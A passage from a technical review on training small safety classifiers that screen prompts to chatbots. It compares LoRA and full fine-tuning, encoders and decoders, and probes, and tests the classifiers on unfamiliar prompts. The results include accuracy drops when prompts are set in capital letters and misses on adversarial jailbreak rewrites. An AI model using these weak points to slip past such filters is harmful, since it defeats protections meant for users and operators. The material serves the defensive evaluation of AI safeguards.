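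The result of this toy example depends on the numbers chosen. If the blunt unsafe prompt had features (1, 2), intent would get the larger weight, and an indirect prompt with features (0, 2) would end up on the unsafe side. A real backbone also computes thousands of features, without names like "intent", and training can change them. The example only shows that correct labels and a perfect score on the base test do not rule out such misses. A later section describes experiments that test whether real guard models depend on wording in this way.

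### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning, the algorithm updates every weight in the model. This takes a lot of memory because Adam uses a gradient and two running averages for each weight it trains, in addition to the weight itself. At 32 bits per number, these three extra numbers take up about 4.8 gigabytes for the 396 million weights that Alderete and colleagues trained, and about 84 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights.

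LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the pretrained weights frozen and trains a small correction to them. For a pretrained matrix W, the adapted matrix is

W + sBA

If W has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it contains 1,048,576 weights. With a rank r of 16, A has 16 rows and 1,024 columns, and B has 1,024 rows and 16 columns. Together they contain 32,768 weights, or 3.1% as many. The product BA is as large as W, but A first reduces the input vector to 16 numbers, and B builds the whole correction from those. Alderete and colleagues added corrections of this rank to every attention and feed-forward matrix, for a total of 8.1 million trained weights. The gradients and averages for these weights take up about 0.1 gigabytes of extra memory. After training, a developer can add sBA to W once and discard A and B, so the finished classifier runs as fast as the original model.

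Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. BA is then zero, so the model behaves exactly as it did before. If G is the gradient that full fine-tuning would use for W, the gradients for the two small matrices are

for A: sBᵀG

for B: sGAᵀ

*The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses these formulas to analyse LoRA's training. B starts at zero, which makes the gradient for A zero, so only B changes in the first step. Under the plain update rule, this changes W by −ηs²GAᵀA, which is the full gradient restricted to the 16 random input directions in A. From the second step on, A also changes, so these directions can shift towards more useful ones. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would stay at zero and neither matrix would change.

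The scaling factor s sets the strength of the correction. The original formula is s = α/r, where the developer chooses α, so s shrinks as the rank r grows. Alderete and colleagues used α/√r instead, which keeps the gradients from becoming too small at high ranks. With α at 64 and r at 16, their s is 16, whereas the original formula would give 4.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the scaling factor, the learning rate and the starting values all work by changing the size of the update. They also calculate how quickly LoRA's updates grow in a simplified model with random gradients, s equal to 1 and the same learning rate for both methods. The mean squared change to a matrix grows at r/m times the rate of full fine-tuning, where m is the length of the input vector. For rank 16 and vectors of 1,024 entries, that is 1/64. Real gradients are not random, so this is a rough guide at best, but it fits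 the common practice of giving LoRA a higher learning rate. Alderete and colleagues started LoRA's learning rate at ten times that of full fine-tuning.

### How many directions a full update uses

LoRA rests partly on the hypothesis that fine-tuning needs to change a matrix in only a few directions. Researchers can check this with singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces σuvᵀ. Each piece measures how far the input points in direction v and adds a proportional amount of direction u to the output. The singular value σ is the strength of the piece, and the rank of the matrix is the number of pieces with a strength above zero. A LoRA correction with its rank set to 16 has at most 16 such pieces.

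A two-label classifier might need weight changes in only a few directions, because its gradients can have low rank. If the last matrix in the backbone produces h directly from an input x, its gradient for each prompt is (p − y)wxᵀ. The sum over a batch is w times a single row vector, so it has rank one however many prompts the batch contains. In lower layers, attention and the steps between matrices produce different gradients for different tokens, which adds more directions. Adam's rescaling of individual weights also raises the rank. The argument is therefore only suggestive, and it doesn't cover models trained to write text, whose gradients involve thousands of vocabulary tokens.

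In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code, with all weights trainable. For each weight matrix, they counted the directions needed to account for 90% of the variance in its change. At the first checkpoint, after 250 million tokens, the count was already 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA correction, and it grew with further training. Feed-forward matrices needed more directions than attention matrices, and middle layers needed more than the first and last layers.

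Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning tends to produce high-rank updates, but said that a low-rank update that works as well may still exist. They also noted that early LoRA experiments used classification tasks that are easy for models with billions of weights. They had measured only continued pretraining, so they thought that fine-tuning on instructions might give lower ranks.

Altaf's measurements partly fill that gap. He fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 instruction examples and found that 90% of the update's energy, the sum of its squared strengths, took up 54% of the available directions. So the update from a short fine-tuning run also has high rank by the measure that Biderman and colleagues used. The same update looks different by other measures. The table compares Altaf's update with one from training on scrambled text and with a random matrix.

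| Average over all matrices | Instruction fine-tuning | Scrambled text | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions with at least 1% of the top strength, share of maximum | 97.3% | 94.1% | 99.6% |
| Directions that hold 90% of the energy, share of maximum | 54.1% | 44.0% | 71.6% |
| Total energy divided by the top direction's energy, share of maximum | 9.7% | 4.2% | 43.6% |
| Share of energy in the top direction | 4.2% | 9.0% | 0.6% |

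Fine-tuning looks almost indistinguishable from noise in the first row but far from noise in the third. Altaf attributes the difference to updates having a few strong directions and many weak ones. Measures that count directions mostly reflect the weak ones. He found the same pattern in 13 pairs of released models with up to 8 billion weights. An update can therefore have high rank and still concentrate an unusually large share of its change in a few directions.

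The strong directions may leave out some of what the model learned. *How Does SAM-3 Adapt?* (2026) reports on an image-segmentation model whose full updates compressed well. Low-rank copies of the attention updates performed better as their rank rose, but not as well as the original. LoRA often changed different parts of the model than full fine-tuning did, and it appears to find a different solution, at least in that model.

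Altaf's controls also limit what anyone can infer from the shape of an update. Fine-tuning on instructions, Wikipedia articles and Python code produced similar shapes. The most concentrated update came from Wikipedia text with its words in random order, which left the model almost nothing to learn beyond word frequencies. A developer could not tell from the shape of an update whether a safety classifier had learned to detect harmful intent or only blunt words.

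The same caution applies to reports that fine-tuning barely alters the pretrained matrices. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), for instance, supervised fine-tuning changed the singular values of attention matrices by no more than 0.005. But small changes in many directions can add up. When Altaf added a random update as large as a real post-training update to a model, the model's effective rank, a summary of its singular values, barely changed, but its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 60% to 5%.

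### LoRA's new directions in text classifiers

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) report the most relevant measurements for classifiers in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small encoder, on six text classification tasks, none of which involved prompt safety. For each task, they trained models with LoRA and with full fine-tuning to about equal accuracy, then compared the fine-tuned weight matrices with the pretrained ones.

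"LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence" compares the ten strongest directions of each fine-tuned matrix with every direction of the pretrained matrix. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It calls a direction an "intruder dimension" if its best match is below a chosen cutoff. LoRA models with ranks up to 16 consistently had intruder dimensions, and fully fine-tuned models almost never did. Llama models fine-tuned on code, mathematics and chat showed the same difference, so it is not specific to classification.

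An update's concentration helps explain why. Suppose two updates have the same total energy, one spread evenly over 16 directions and the other over 1,024. Each direction in the first update is eight times as strong as each direction in the second. Real updates are less even. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) applies the same idea to individual layers, using the singular values of each pretrained matrix to predict how strong a LoRA correction must be before it creates a new leading direction. Full fine-tuning stayed far below this threshold in every layer.

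The predictions were within a factor of two of the measured threshold for 82% of layers. Assigning every layer of a model the same typical value gave 83%, but that value is known only after measuring the fine-tuned model, and it cannot rank the layers. The predictions, by contrast, could separate layers with intruder dimensions from those without, with an average AUROC of 0.89. These tests used models fine-tuned on mathematics and instructions, so they do not show where the threshold lies for a safety classifier.

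### How new directions cause forgetting

Forgetting means a model gets worse at something it could do before fine-tuning. It happens because all inputs share the same weights. If training adds a term σuvᵀ to a weight matrix, the matrix's output for any input x changes by σ(v·x)u, which is zero only if x has no component along v. The loss covers only the prompts labelled for safety, so it includes no penalty for changing the weights along directions that matter for other text.

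Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether intruder dimensions are responsible for forgetting, which they measured as the rise in RoBERTa's prediction error on a sample of its pretraining text. Across training runs on one classification task with different learning rates, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting but no significant relation to test accuracy.

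A correlation could have another cause, such as the learning rate, so they also changed the fine-tuned weights directly. In a classifier that detects duplicate questions, they reduced the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 70% of its strength. Accuracy stayed the same, and forgetting fell by 33.2%. When they weakened pretrained directions of similar strength instead, forgetting increased. This is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause at least part of the forgetting in these models. The experiment also answers much of an objection in *VeFA* (2025), that a drop in cosine similarity between directions need not mean a loss of knowledge, because it measured forgetting directly.

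Although LoRA can introduce intruder dimensions, it forgot less than full fine-tuning on all six classification tasks at equal accuracy. Biderman and colleagues had found the same tendency in models trained on code. After instruction fine-tuning, a Llama model averaged 0.509 on three general reasoning tests with LoRA at rank 64 and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. For models trained on mathematics, the difference almost disappeared at rank 256. LoRA also lost its advantage at high learning rates, where Shuttleworth and colleagues' LoRA classifiers had many intruder dimensions and forgot more than the fully fine-tuned one.

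The evidence on rank is less consistent. Biderman and colleagues found that higher ranks generally led to more learning and more forgetting. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports nearly the same forgetting for ranks from 1 to 32 when the old and new tasks use very different directions. On real benchmarks this held only approximately, with variation of 10% to 19%. Lowering the rank therefore doesn't reliably reduce forgetting.

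The damage from an update depends heavily on the update's strength and can begin abruptly. Xie and Alanwar multiplied LoRA updates by different factors after training and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

| LoRA correction | Trained strength | Doubled | Quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics, rank 256 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 15,562 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions, rank 16 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 7.8 |

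The Llama model was much closer to its threshold, and it collapsed under conditions that barely affected the Qwen model. When updates were of equal size, layers beyond the threshold caused up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024) had found a similar transition in a simplified mathematical model of attention. That transition depended on the size of the update and the number of layers. A value of s or the learning rate that is harmless for one pretrained model may therefore damage another.

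A safety classifier does not have to write fluent text, so some forgetting does no harm. But it may need its pretrained knowledge to recognise slang, technical terms or languages that are rare in its training data. Losing that knowledge would make it miss unfamiliar unsafe prompts without changing its score on the base test, much as the number of intruder dimensions had no clear relation to test accuracy in RoBERTa. This failure would differ from the one in the two-feature example, where the classifier had no earlier knowledge to lose. It remains a hypothesis for safety classifiers, because Shuttleworth and colleagues measured how well RoBERTa predicted its pretraining text, not how well it classified unfamiliar prompts, and Alderete and colleagues did not keep their classifiers' weights, so nobody can check them for intruder dimensions.

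Repeated fine-tuning is a particular concern for a classifier that needs regular updates. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, adding each LoRA correction to the weights before starting the next task. Each task added new intruder dimensions, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks. They suggest keeping each task's correction separate.

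## Choosing which weights to train and what the model outputs

Before training a classifier, a developer has to choose which pretrained model to use, which weights to update and what form the output takes. These choices can change the running cost a hundredfold. They usually change accuracy on a base test by only a few points, and two training runs of the same classifier can differ by as much.

### What each choice changes and costs

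The pretrained model can be an encoder or a decoder. Both can label a prompt, but only a decoder can write a reason for its label. The table lists the other options.

| Choice | What training has to change | Cost at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: a new head on a frozen backbone | Only the head, so the backbone's vectors must already separate safe from unsafe prompts | One pass through the backbone, or almost nothing if the main model has already computed the vectors |
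| Weights: LoRA | A small correction to each chosen matrix | One pass, once the developer has merged the correction |
| Weights: full fine-tuning | Every weight | One pass, with a full copy of the model for each classifier |
| Output: label from a head | The head learns a boundary, and the backbone makes the two classes easier to separate | One pass |
| Output: one verdict token | The final vector must make the existing output layer rank the right verdict above every other token | One pass |
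| Output: verdict, then a reason | The model must also learn to predict a sentence | One pass if the operator stops after the verdict, plus one step per token if not |

Outputting the verdict as a token seems to require more of LoRA than using a classification head does. In the decoder that Alderete and colleagues trained, the output layer turns a vector of 1,024 numbers into scores for 50,368 tokens. LoRA leaves that layer frozen, so it can change the verdict only by changing the vector.

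Writing out a label also takes a lot of compute when the classifier has to give many verdicts. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a 0.8B model that screens a response while the main model is still writing it. Generating a label after every token would multiply the compute needed, so the developers replaced the written label with a linear head. Because the model is a decoder, a single pass gives a verdict at every point in the response, whereas an encoder would have to reprocess the whole text after each new token. Verdicts at every token don't help a prompt filter, because the prompt is complete when it arrives.

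### A matched comparison

Most studies of these choices change several things at once, such as the model's size, training data and output. Alderete and colleagues avoided this by using an encoder and a decoder from the Ettin suite, each with about 400 million weights. Ettin's developers pretrained both on the same 2 trillion tokens, with the same tokenizer and layer sizes. The encoder learned to fill in hidden words, and the decoder learned to predict the next word.

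The experiment had eight training conditions. The decoder answered in three forms (head, verdict token, verdict with reason), and the encoder used a head. The researchers trained each of these four setups with LoRA, which updated 8,114,176 weights in the backbone, and separately with full fine-tuning, which updated all 396 million. Every model trained for one pass over the same 29,095 rows of Aegis 2.0 and then classified the same 1,709 test prompts.

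Most conditions had 15 training runs, each with a different seed. A seed is a number that sets the random choices in a run, here the starting values of new weights and the order of the prompts. The two conditions with reasons had nine seeds each, because generating text is slow and one planned seed produced overlong answers.

A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real, so the researchers set a stricter rule for equivalence in advance. Two methods count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies within 2 points of zero. If the interval crosses that limit, the result is inconclusive. The table gives balanced accuracy, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

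| Condition | LoRA, % | Full fine-tuning, % | Full minus LoRA, points (90% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, head | 82.6 (2.0) | 84.6 (0.4) | 2.06 (1.17 to 2.95) | Inconclusive |
| Decoder, head | 78.0 (1.8) | 80.8 (0.9) | 2.75 (1.87 to 3.64) | Inconclusive |
| Decoder, verdict | 78.7 (2.0) | 81.3 (1.3) | 2.65 (1.59 to 3.70) | Inconclusive |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | 82.7 (1.3) | 82.6 (1.5) | −0.08 (−1.25 to 1.08) | Equivalent |
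| Encoder, head, after a learning-rate search | 84.4 (0.7) | 84.1 (0.6) | −0.37 (−0.75 to 0.00) | Equivalent |

Before training, both models scored about 50%, no better than chance. Ministral 3 8B, a general model from Mistral AI, scored 76.8% to 78.9% on the same prompts with instructions but no safety training, although it did better than the small classifiers on some unfamiliar prompts. The paper is a preprint, mostly by staff of Fiddler AI, which sells AI monitoring tools. It covers one model size and one training dataset.

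### LoRA or full fine-tuning

In the first three rows, full fine-tuning scores 2 to 3 points higher than LoRA. Ten of the 15 LoRA encoders scored below the worst fully fine-tuned one, so a few failed runs do not explain the gap. But both methods used learning rates taken from earlier research, 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning.

Alderete and colleagues searched learning rates on the encoder for full fine-tuning and LoRA, with five seeds per rate. Both methods did best at a quarter of the preset rate. At the preset rate, LoRA scored 3.4 points below its best and full fine-tuning only 0.2 below, so the original comparison had put LoRA at a disadvantage.

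At the new rates, with 15 seeds each, the two methods were equivalent on the test set. Full fine-tuning scored 0.56 points lower than the 84.63% it reached at its preset rate, but even that earlier score is only 0.18 points above LoRA's 84.45%. The choice of rate for full fine-tuning therefore hardly affects the conclusion.

The researchers did not run the same search on the decoder, but they halved the preset learning rate and retrained the LoRA decoder with a verdict token, which gained 1.67 points. Part of LoRA's deficit on the decoder is probably also due to its learning rate.

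Changing the output from a head to a verdict token added 0.67 points under LoRA and 0.57 under full fine-tuning, and both 95% intervals include zero. If freezing the output layer hurts LoRA, the effect is too small to detect in this experiment.

### Encoders and decoders

When both models were fully fine-tuned with a classification head, the encoder beat the decoder by 3.9 points, a larger gap than the one between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The encoder's lead was 7.4 points after 4,000 training rows and shrank as training went on, so more data might reduce it further. Some of the gap may also come from the head's input, which is the average of the token vectors in the encoder and the last token's vector in the decoder.

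Jeon and colleagues compared two Ettin encoders with much larger decoders. Their classifiers judged 42,899 chatbot answers, including answers to attacks spread over several turns. The table shows four of the classifiers.

| Judge | F1, % | Harmful answers missed, % | Answers flagged, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with AILuminate's instructions | 76.7 | 20.8 | 5.1 |
| Ettin encoder, 150M | 54.7 | 42.2 | 4.8 |
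| Ettin encoder, 400M | 44.9 | 14.6 | 13.4 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 38.5 | 65.8 | 3.5 |

Both encoders beat Llama Guard 4, though they are about 1% and 3% of its size. The instructed Claude model did better than both, but most of the test cases came from AILuminate's own benchmark, so the model's instructions probably fit the labels. The results provide little evidence about the effect of architecture, because the models also differed in size and training data. The labels are also a problem because they describe the prompts rather than the answers.

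The 400M encoder missed far fewer harmful answers than the 150M one, mainly because it flagged almost three times as many answers. Its AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.929 against 0.939, so it was no better overall at ranking harmful answers above safe ones. Jeon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that larger encoders are more robust.

The difference in speed is much clearer. On a machine with eight GPUs, the 150M encoder handled 245 conversations per second and Llama Guard 4 handled 1.3. At the machine's price of $22.03 an hour, checking a million conversations would cost about $25 with the encoder and $4,700 with Llama Guard 4. Most of this gap probably comes from the difference in model size.

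An encoder can also perform several classification tasks in one pass. GLiGuard's input lists the possible labels next to the text, and a small network scores each label from its vector. By default, a prompt counts as unsafe if the model assigns it a category of harm, even if the main label is "safe", so this rule can only increase the number of prompts flagged. Zaratiana and colleagues found that it raised F1 by 4.3 points on SimpleSafetyTests, whose prompts are clearly harmful, and lowered it by 4.0 points on the OpenAI Moderation set, where it caused more false alarms.

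### Training on a reason

Changing the training answers produced the largest gain in the matched comparison. Alderete and colleagues had Ministral 3 8B write one sentence for each training prompt, explaining the label a human had chosen. For example, the sentence for a question about local traffic described it as a neutral request for public information. They then trained the decoder on the verdict followed by this sentence.

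The decoder gives its verdict before the reason, so the reason can affect the verdict only through training. Training on the reason raises the number of tokens that contribute to the loss from 2 per prompt to an average of 37. At run time, an operator can avoid the extra computation by stopping the model after the verdict, whereas GuardReasoner has to write its reasoning first. Alderete and colleagues also cite experiments by Wadhwa and colleagues (2024), in which models trained with the reason after the label did better on every dataset than models trained with the reason before it.

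With a longer answer, LoRA gained 4.0 points (95% interval 2.6 to 5.4), enough to catch up with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning gained 1.3 points, and its interval just includes zero. The researchers had expected a longer answer to be harder for LoRA because it trains so few weights.

To find the source of the gain, they retrained the LoRA decoder with other sentences in place of the reasons:

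| Training answer | Balanced accuracy, % | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 78.7 | 0% |
| Verdict and the same fixed sentence every time | 78.2 | None |
| Verdict and a reason for another prompt with any label | 80.3 | 42% |
| Verdict and a reason for another prompt with the same label | 81.1 | 60% |
| Verdict and the prompt's own reason | 82.7 | 100% |

The fixed sentence was as long as an average reason, so the extra length alone does not help. The decoder learned this sentence within a few hundred steps, after which the sentence added almost nothing to the loss. The borrowed reasons described other prompts, so they were impossible to predict and kept the loss high until the end of training. They still preserved about half of the gain. The rest of the gain seems to depend on a reason that fits the prompt.

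The learning rate also complicates this result. Halving the preset rate for the verdict-only decoder raised its score to 80.4%, about the same as with borrowed reasons, and reduced the advantage of proper reasons from 4.0 to 2.3 points. Borrowed reasons may therefore work partly like a lower learning rate. Adam rescales its steps, so sentences that the model cannot predict would leave a smaller share of each step for the verdict. Alderete and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also did not retrain the decoder with proper reasons at a lower rate, so the gain from proper reasons is unknown when the learning rate is tuned for both decoders.

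A model's written reasons are a poor check on its verdicts. A separate classifier, given only the LoRA decoder's reasons with words that name the label masked, recovered the decoder's verdict 97.6% of the time. The decoder was wrong far more than 2.4% of the time, so most of its wrong verdicts must have come with reasons that supported them. Marking the words that explain a label takes less computation than writing reasons. The encoder in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* does this with the same vectors it uses to produce the label.

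### Frozen backbones and probes

A developer can freeze the backbone if its vectors already separate safe from unsafe prompts, and can test this with a linear probe, the simplest kind of head. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.9 for probes that predict harmful intent, and about 0.9 even in early layers. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes a larger head, with 12.6 million weights, on the frozen Llama-3.1-8B. This head reached an F1 of 83.5% on Aegis, with a recall of 81.4%, so it missed almost one in five unsafe examples.

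Running a separate 8B model just to feed a small head, or probe, would waste compute. Placing the probe on the main model avoids this, because the main model has to process the prompt anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) points out that the probe is then the only extra computation. The operator needs access to the main model's internal vectors, which rules out probes for most companies that rent a model from someone else.

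In Anthropic's 2025 paper *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested probes and models with only some of their weights retrained. They trained both on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The test data also included real attacks and methods of disguise that were missing from the training data. The researchers measured recall at false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, the range that matters most in practice.

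Retraining only the last layer of the main model worked about as well as a separate classifier that adds 25% to the main model's computing cost. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement. The better probes performed between separate classifiers that add 2% and 9%. (Anthropic keeps the exact cost of its own methods confidential, but its illustrative figures are about 4% for the retrained layer and 0.1% for the cheapest probes.)

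How a probe combines tokens made a large difference. A probe on the average vector did worse than the smallest separate classifier, because a short harmful passage barely changes the average of a long prompt. The better version scores every token, keeps a moving average that gives half its weight to the newest token, and takes the highest value. If five tokens in a row score 0.9 and the other 95 score 0.05, the plain average of the scores is 0.09, but the moving average peaks at 0.87. Length is still a problem, though. In Google's tests for Gemini, probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones.

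The Anthropic study also shows that a base test can mislead. On new prompts of the same kind as the training data, the partly retrained models had a much higher loss than fully trained models that did equally well on the attacks. A developer who compared them by this loss would have rejected some of the best classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the partly retrained models generalise better because they build on a larger model. The attackers did not know about these classifiers or target them, so the results may overstate how well the probes would hold up in use.

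Ant Group first fine-tuned the backbone of its guard model for AI agents to write out an analysis of security risks, such as malicious code requests (*SingGuard-NSFA*, 2026). It then froze the backbone and trained a small head for each type of risk on the last token's vector. Adding a new type of risk requires a new head but no change to the backbone. A check takes about 50 milliseconds, and increasing the number of heads from 5 to 50,000 adds only 9 milliseconds.

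The developers also trained heads for these risks on a frozen Llama Guard 3, a model built for a different set of harms. F1 rose by 17.6 points on their own multilingual prompts but by less than 10 on prompts adapted from other benchmarks, according to Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA*. New heads can therefore improve a frozen guard model's detection of risks that its original labels don't cover, though the smaller gain on the adapted prompts suggests that some of the improvement is specific to the developers' prompts.

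Freezing the backbone does not prevent shortcuts either. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and that a threshold chosen on one dataset did not suit another.

### How often seeds reverse a ranking

Many developers train each version of a classifier once and keep the one with the highest score. This is risky because a version can score higher by chance. The 15 LoRA encoders trained at the preset rate differed only in their seeds, but their scores ranged from 77.7% to 84.6%.

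We can use the published scores for each seed to count how often a single run of the weaker method beats a single run of the stronger one. Where only means and standard deviations are available, we can estimate this frequency by assuming the scores are normally distributed.

| Comparison | Difference in means, points | Single runs that reverse the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA decoder, with reasons or verdict only | 4.0 | 3 of 135 pairs (2%) |
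| Encoder at preset rates, full fine-tuning or LoRA | 2.1 | 16 of 225 pairs (7%) |
| Encoder at searched rates, LoRA or full fine-tuning | 0.4 | About 34% |
| LoRA decoder, verdict token or head | 0.7 | About 40% |

A single pair of runs is thus usually enough to rank methods 4 points apart, but for differences below 1 point it is not much better than tossing a coin. The number of runs needed per method is roughly

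n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / d)²

where σ is the standard deviation across seeds and d is the difference to detect. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect 2 points, a developer needs about 16 runs per method if σ is 2 and about 4 if σ is 1. A good learning rate helps here as well, since it cut LoRA's standard deviation on the encoder from 2.0 to 0.65. At this model size the runs are cheap. The whole project, including pilots and follow-ups, cost Alderete and colleagues $88.60 in rented GPU time.

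For a filter that only has to label prompts, a small encoder with a classification head is a sensible starting point. The developer can choose between LoRA and full fine-tuning based on available memory, after searching the learning rate for both. A decoder makes more sense if the filter also has to screen responses as they are generated, and training it to give a reason after its verdict is worthwhile, particularly with LoRA. Operators who run their own main model should try a probe or a retrained last layer before adding a separate classifier. These recommendations rest on few studies, and only the matched comparison isolates the effect of each choice.

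The developer also has to deploy a single run, whose performance may differ from the average. The validation set can identify failed runs, but it cannot fully distinguish between the rest. The 15 fully fine-tuned encoders' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points on the base test, but their false positive rates on harmless prompts from OR-Bench, an outside dataset, had a standard deviation of 8.8 points.

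## Testing on prompts unlike the training data

A base test shares its sources, style and labellers with the training data, so it measures only how well a classifier labels more prompts from that dataset. To find out how the classifier handles other prompts, a developer has to test it on prompts from another source.

### What a base test leaves out

Recall on any test is an average over the kinds of unsafe prompt in it:

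recall = sum over all kinds of (share of the unsafe prompts × recall on that kind)

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of short unsafe prompts and 30% of long ones. If 5% of the dataset's unsafe prompts are long, recall on the base test is 87%. But recall is only 60% for an operator who receives as many long unsafe prompts as short ones. If a kind of prompt is missing from the dataset, the classifier could miss every prompt of that kind without changing the base test result.

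Alderete and colleagues found that a change of style alone can make classifiers much less accurate. When they put all the prompts in their base test into capital letters, without changing their meaning, every trained model lost between 8 and 23 points of balanced accuracy. The fully fine-tuned encoder fell from 84.6% to 75.3%. The fully fine-tuned decoder with a classification head fell from 80.8% to 57.6%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. Part of the cause may be that the tokenizer splits capitalized text into different tokens, so the model receives sequences that were rare in its training data.

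### Tests to add

| Test | How it differs from the base test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another dataset | Other sources, authors and labellers | WildJailbreak, 261,538 synthetic prompts |
| Real chat traffic | Prompts that people wrote for their own purposes, few of them unsafe | ToxicChat, 10,165 prompts, 7.3% toxic |
| Harmless prompts that look harmful | Alarming words without harmful intent | OR-Bench, 80,359 harmless prompts |
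| Long prompts | Text that may exceed what the classifier reads | The forum jailbreak collection, median length 209 tokens |
| Other languages | Words and scripts that are rare in the training data | RTP-LX |

A test of harmless prompts needs a matching set of unsafe ones, because a classifier that flags nothing would get a perfect score on the harmless prompts alone. OR-Bench has 655 unsafe prompts that can serve this purpose. Before training, the encoder in Alderete and colleagues' study flagged only 1.5% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, but also only 1.2% of the unsafe ones.

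Real traffic is the most relevant test for an operator, but also the most expensive to label. Measuring recall to within 3 percentage points can take about 1,000 unsafe prompts. If 1% of an operator's prompts are unsafe, finding that many means labelling around 100,000 prompts. Labelling only the flagged prompts would be much cheaper, but it would not reveal the unsafe prompts that the classifier missed.

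A developer with several datasets can also leave out each dataset in turn, train on the rest, and test on the one left out. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a small attack detector, cites a study by Fomin (2026) in which ordinary random splits gave AUROCs up to 8.4 points higher than this method did.

### The 400M models on other prompts

Alderete and colleagues trained all their classifiers on Aegis 2.0 and tested them on WildJailbreak, ToxicChat and OR-Bench. For comparison, they ran the same prompts through Ministral 3 8B, the general model without safety training. Their WildJailbreak sample contains safe and unsafe prompts, and 62% are adversarial rewrites, which disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look like an attack. The table gives balanced accuracy for the first three tests and, for OR-Bench, the share of prompts flagged, all in percent.

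| Model | Base test | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench, harmless | OR-Bench, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, head, LoRA | 78.0 | 54.5 | 75.4 | 61.7 | 78.4 |
| Decoder, head, full | 80.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 | 53.3 | 72.4 |
| Decoder, verdict, LoRA | 78.7 | 55.7 | 76.8 | 66.0 | 81.8 |
| Decoder, verdict, full | 81.3 | 57.7 | 77.8 | 45.7 | 73.9 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason, LoRA | 82.7 | 69.0 | 84.5 | 29.1 | 88.4 |
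| Decoder, verdict and reason, full | 82.6 | 68.7 | 86.3 | 34.2 | 93.0 |
| Encoder, head, LoRA | 82.6 | 63.8 | 79.1 | 37.9 | 89.0 |
| Encoder, head, full | 84.6 | 69.6 | 82.4 | 27.1 | 92.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B, verdict | 76.8 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 2.6 | 94.7 |

Every trained model beats the 8B model's verdict on the base test but trails it by 8 to 23 points on WildJailbreak. The best trained model has a balanced accuracy of 69.6% on WildJailbreak, so its miss rate and false positive rate add up to about 61%, compared with about 45% for the 8B model.

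On OR-Bench, the trained models flag 27% to 66% of the harmless prompts, while the 8B model flags 2% to 3%. The trained models also catch fewer of the unsafe prompts than the 8B model does, so being too strict doesn't fully explain their errors. The fully fine-tuned decoder with a head misses more than a quarter of the unsafe prompts.

The results on ToxicChat are mixed, and both decoders trained to give reasons beat the 8B model there. ToxicChat may simply be closer to the training data, since its prompts also come from conversations with chatbots and are about as short, with a median length of 14 tokens.

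The trained models' lead on the base test also depends partly on how the researchers scored the 8B model. They had counted its written answers as errors when they named neither label. When they instead compared the model's scores for the words "safe" and "unsafe", it reached 78.9%, slightly above the two weakest trained models.

The base test was still useful for comparing the trained models. Averaged over seeds, the eight classifiers rank in the same order on the base test as on WildJailbreak. This must be partly luck, since three of them are within 0.2 points of one another on the base test. The gap between the best and worst classifiers grows from 6.6 points on the base test to 15.1 on WildJailbreak. A base test may therefore be a reasonable way to choose the best of several classifiers trained on the same data, but its scores may poorly predict how well that classifier will work elsewhere.

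The base test also understated the benefit of training on reasons. With LoRA, this training raised the decoder's balanced accuracy by 4.0 points on the base test and by 13.3 points on WildJailbreak. It cut false alarms on OR-Bench from 66.0% to 29.1%, and even training on reasons borrowed from other prompts cut them to between 41% and 44%.

Single runs are much less reliable on these tests. The LoRA encoder's false positive rate on OR-Bench averages 37.9% across seeds, with a standard deviation of 19.6 points. Developers therefore have to run these tests on the exact model they will deploy.

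### Why a new threshold would not close the gap

Raising the threshold might be enough to fix a classifier with too many false alarms, if most unsafe prompts score higher than most harmless ones. If many harmless prompts score higher than unsafe ones, a threshold low enough to catch the unsafe prompts also flags those harmless ones.

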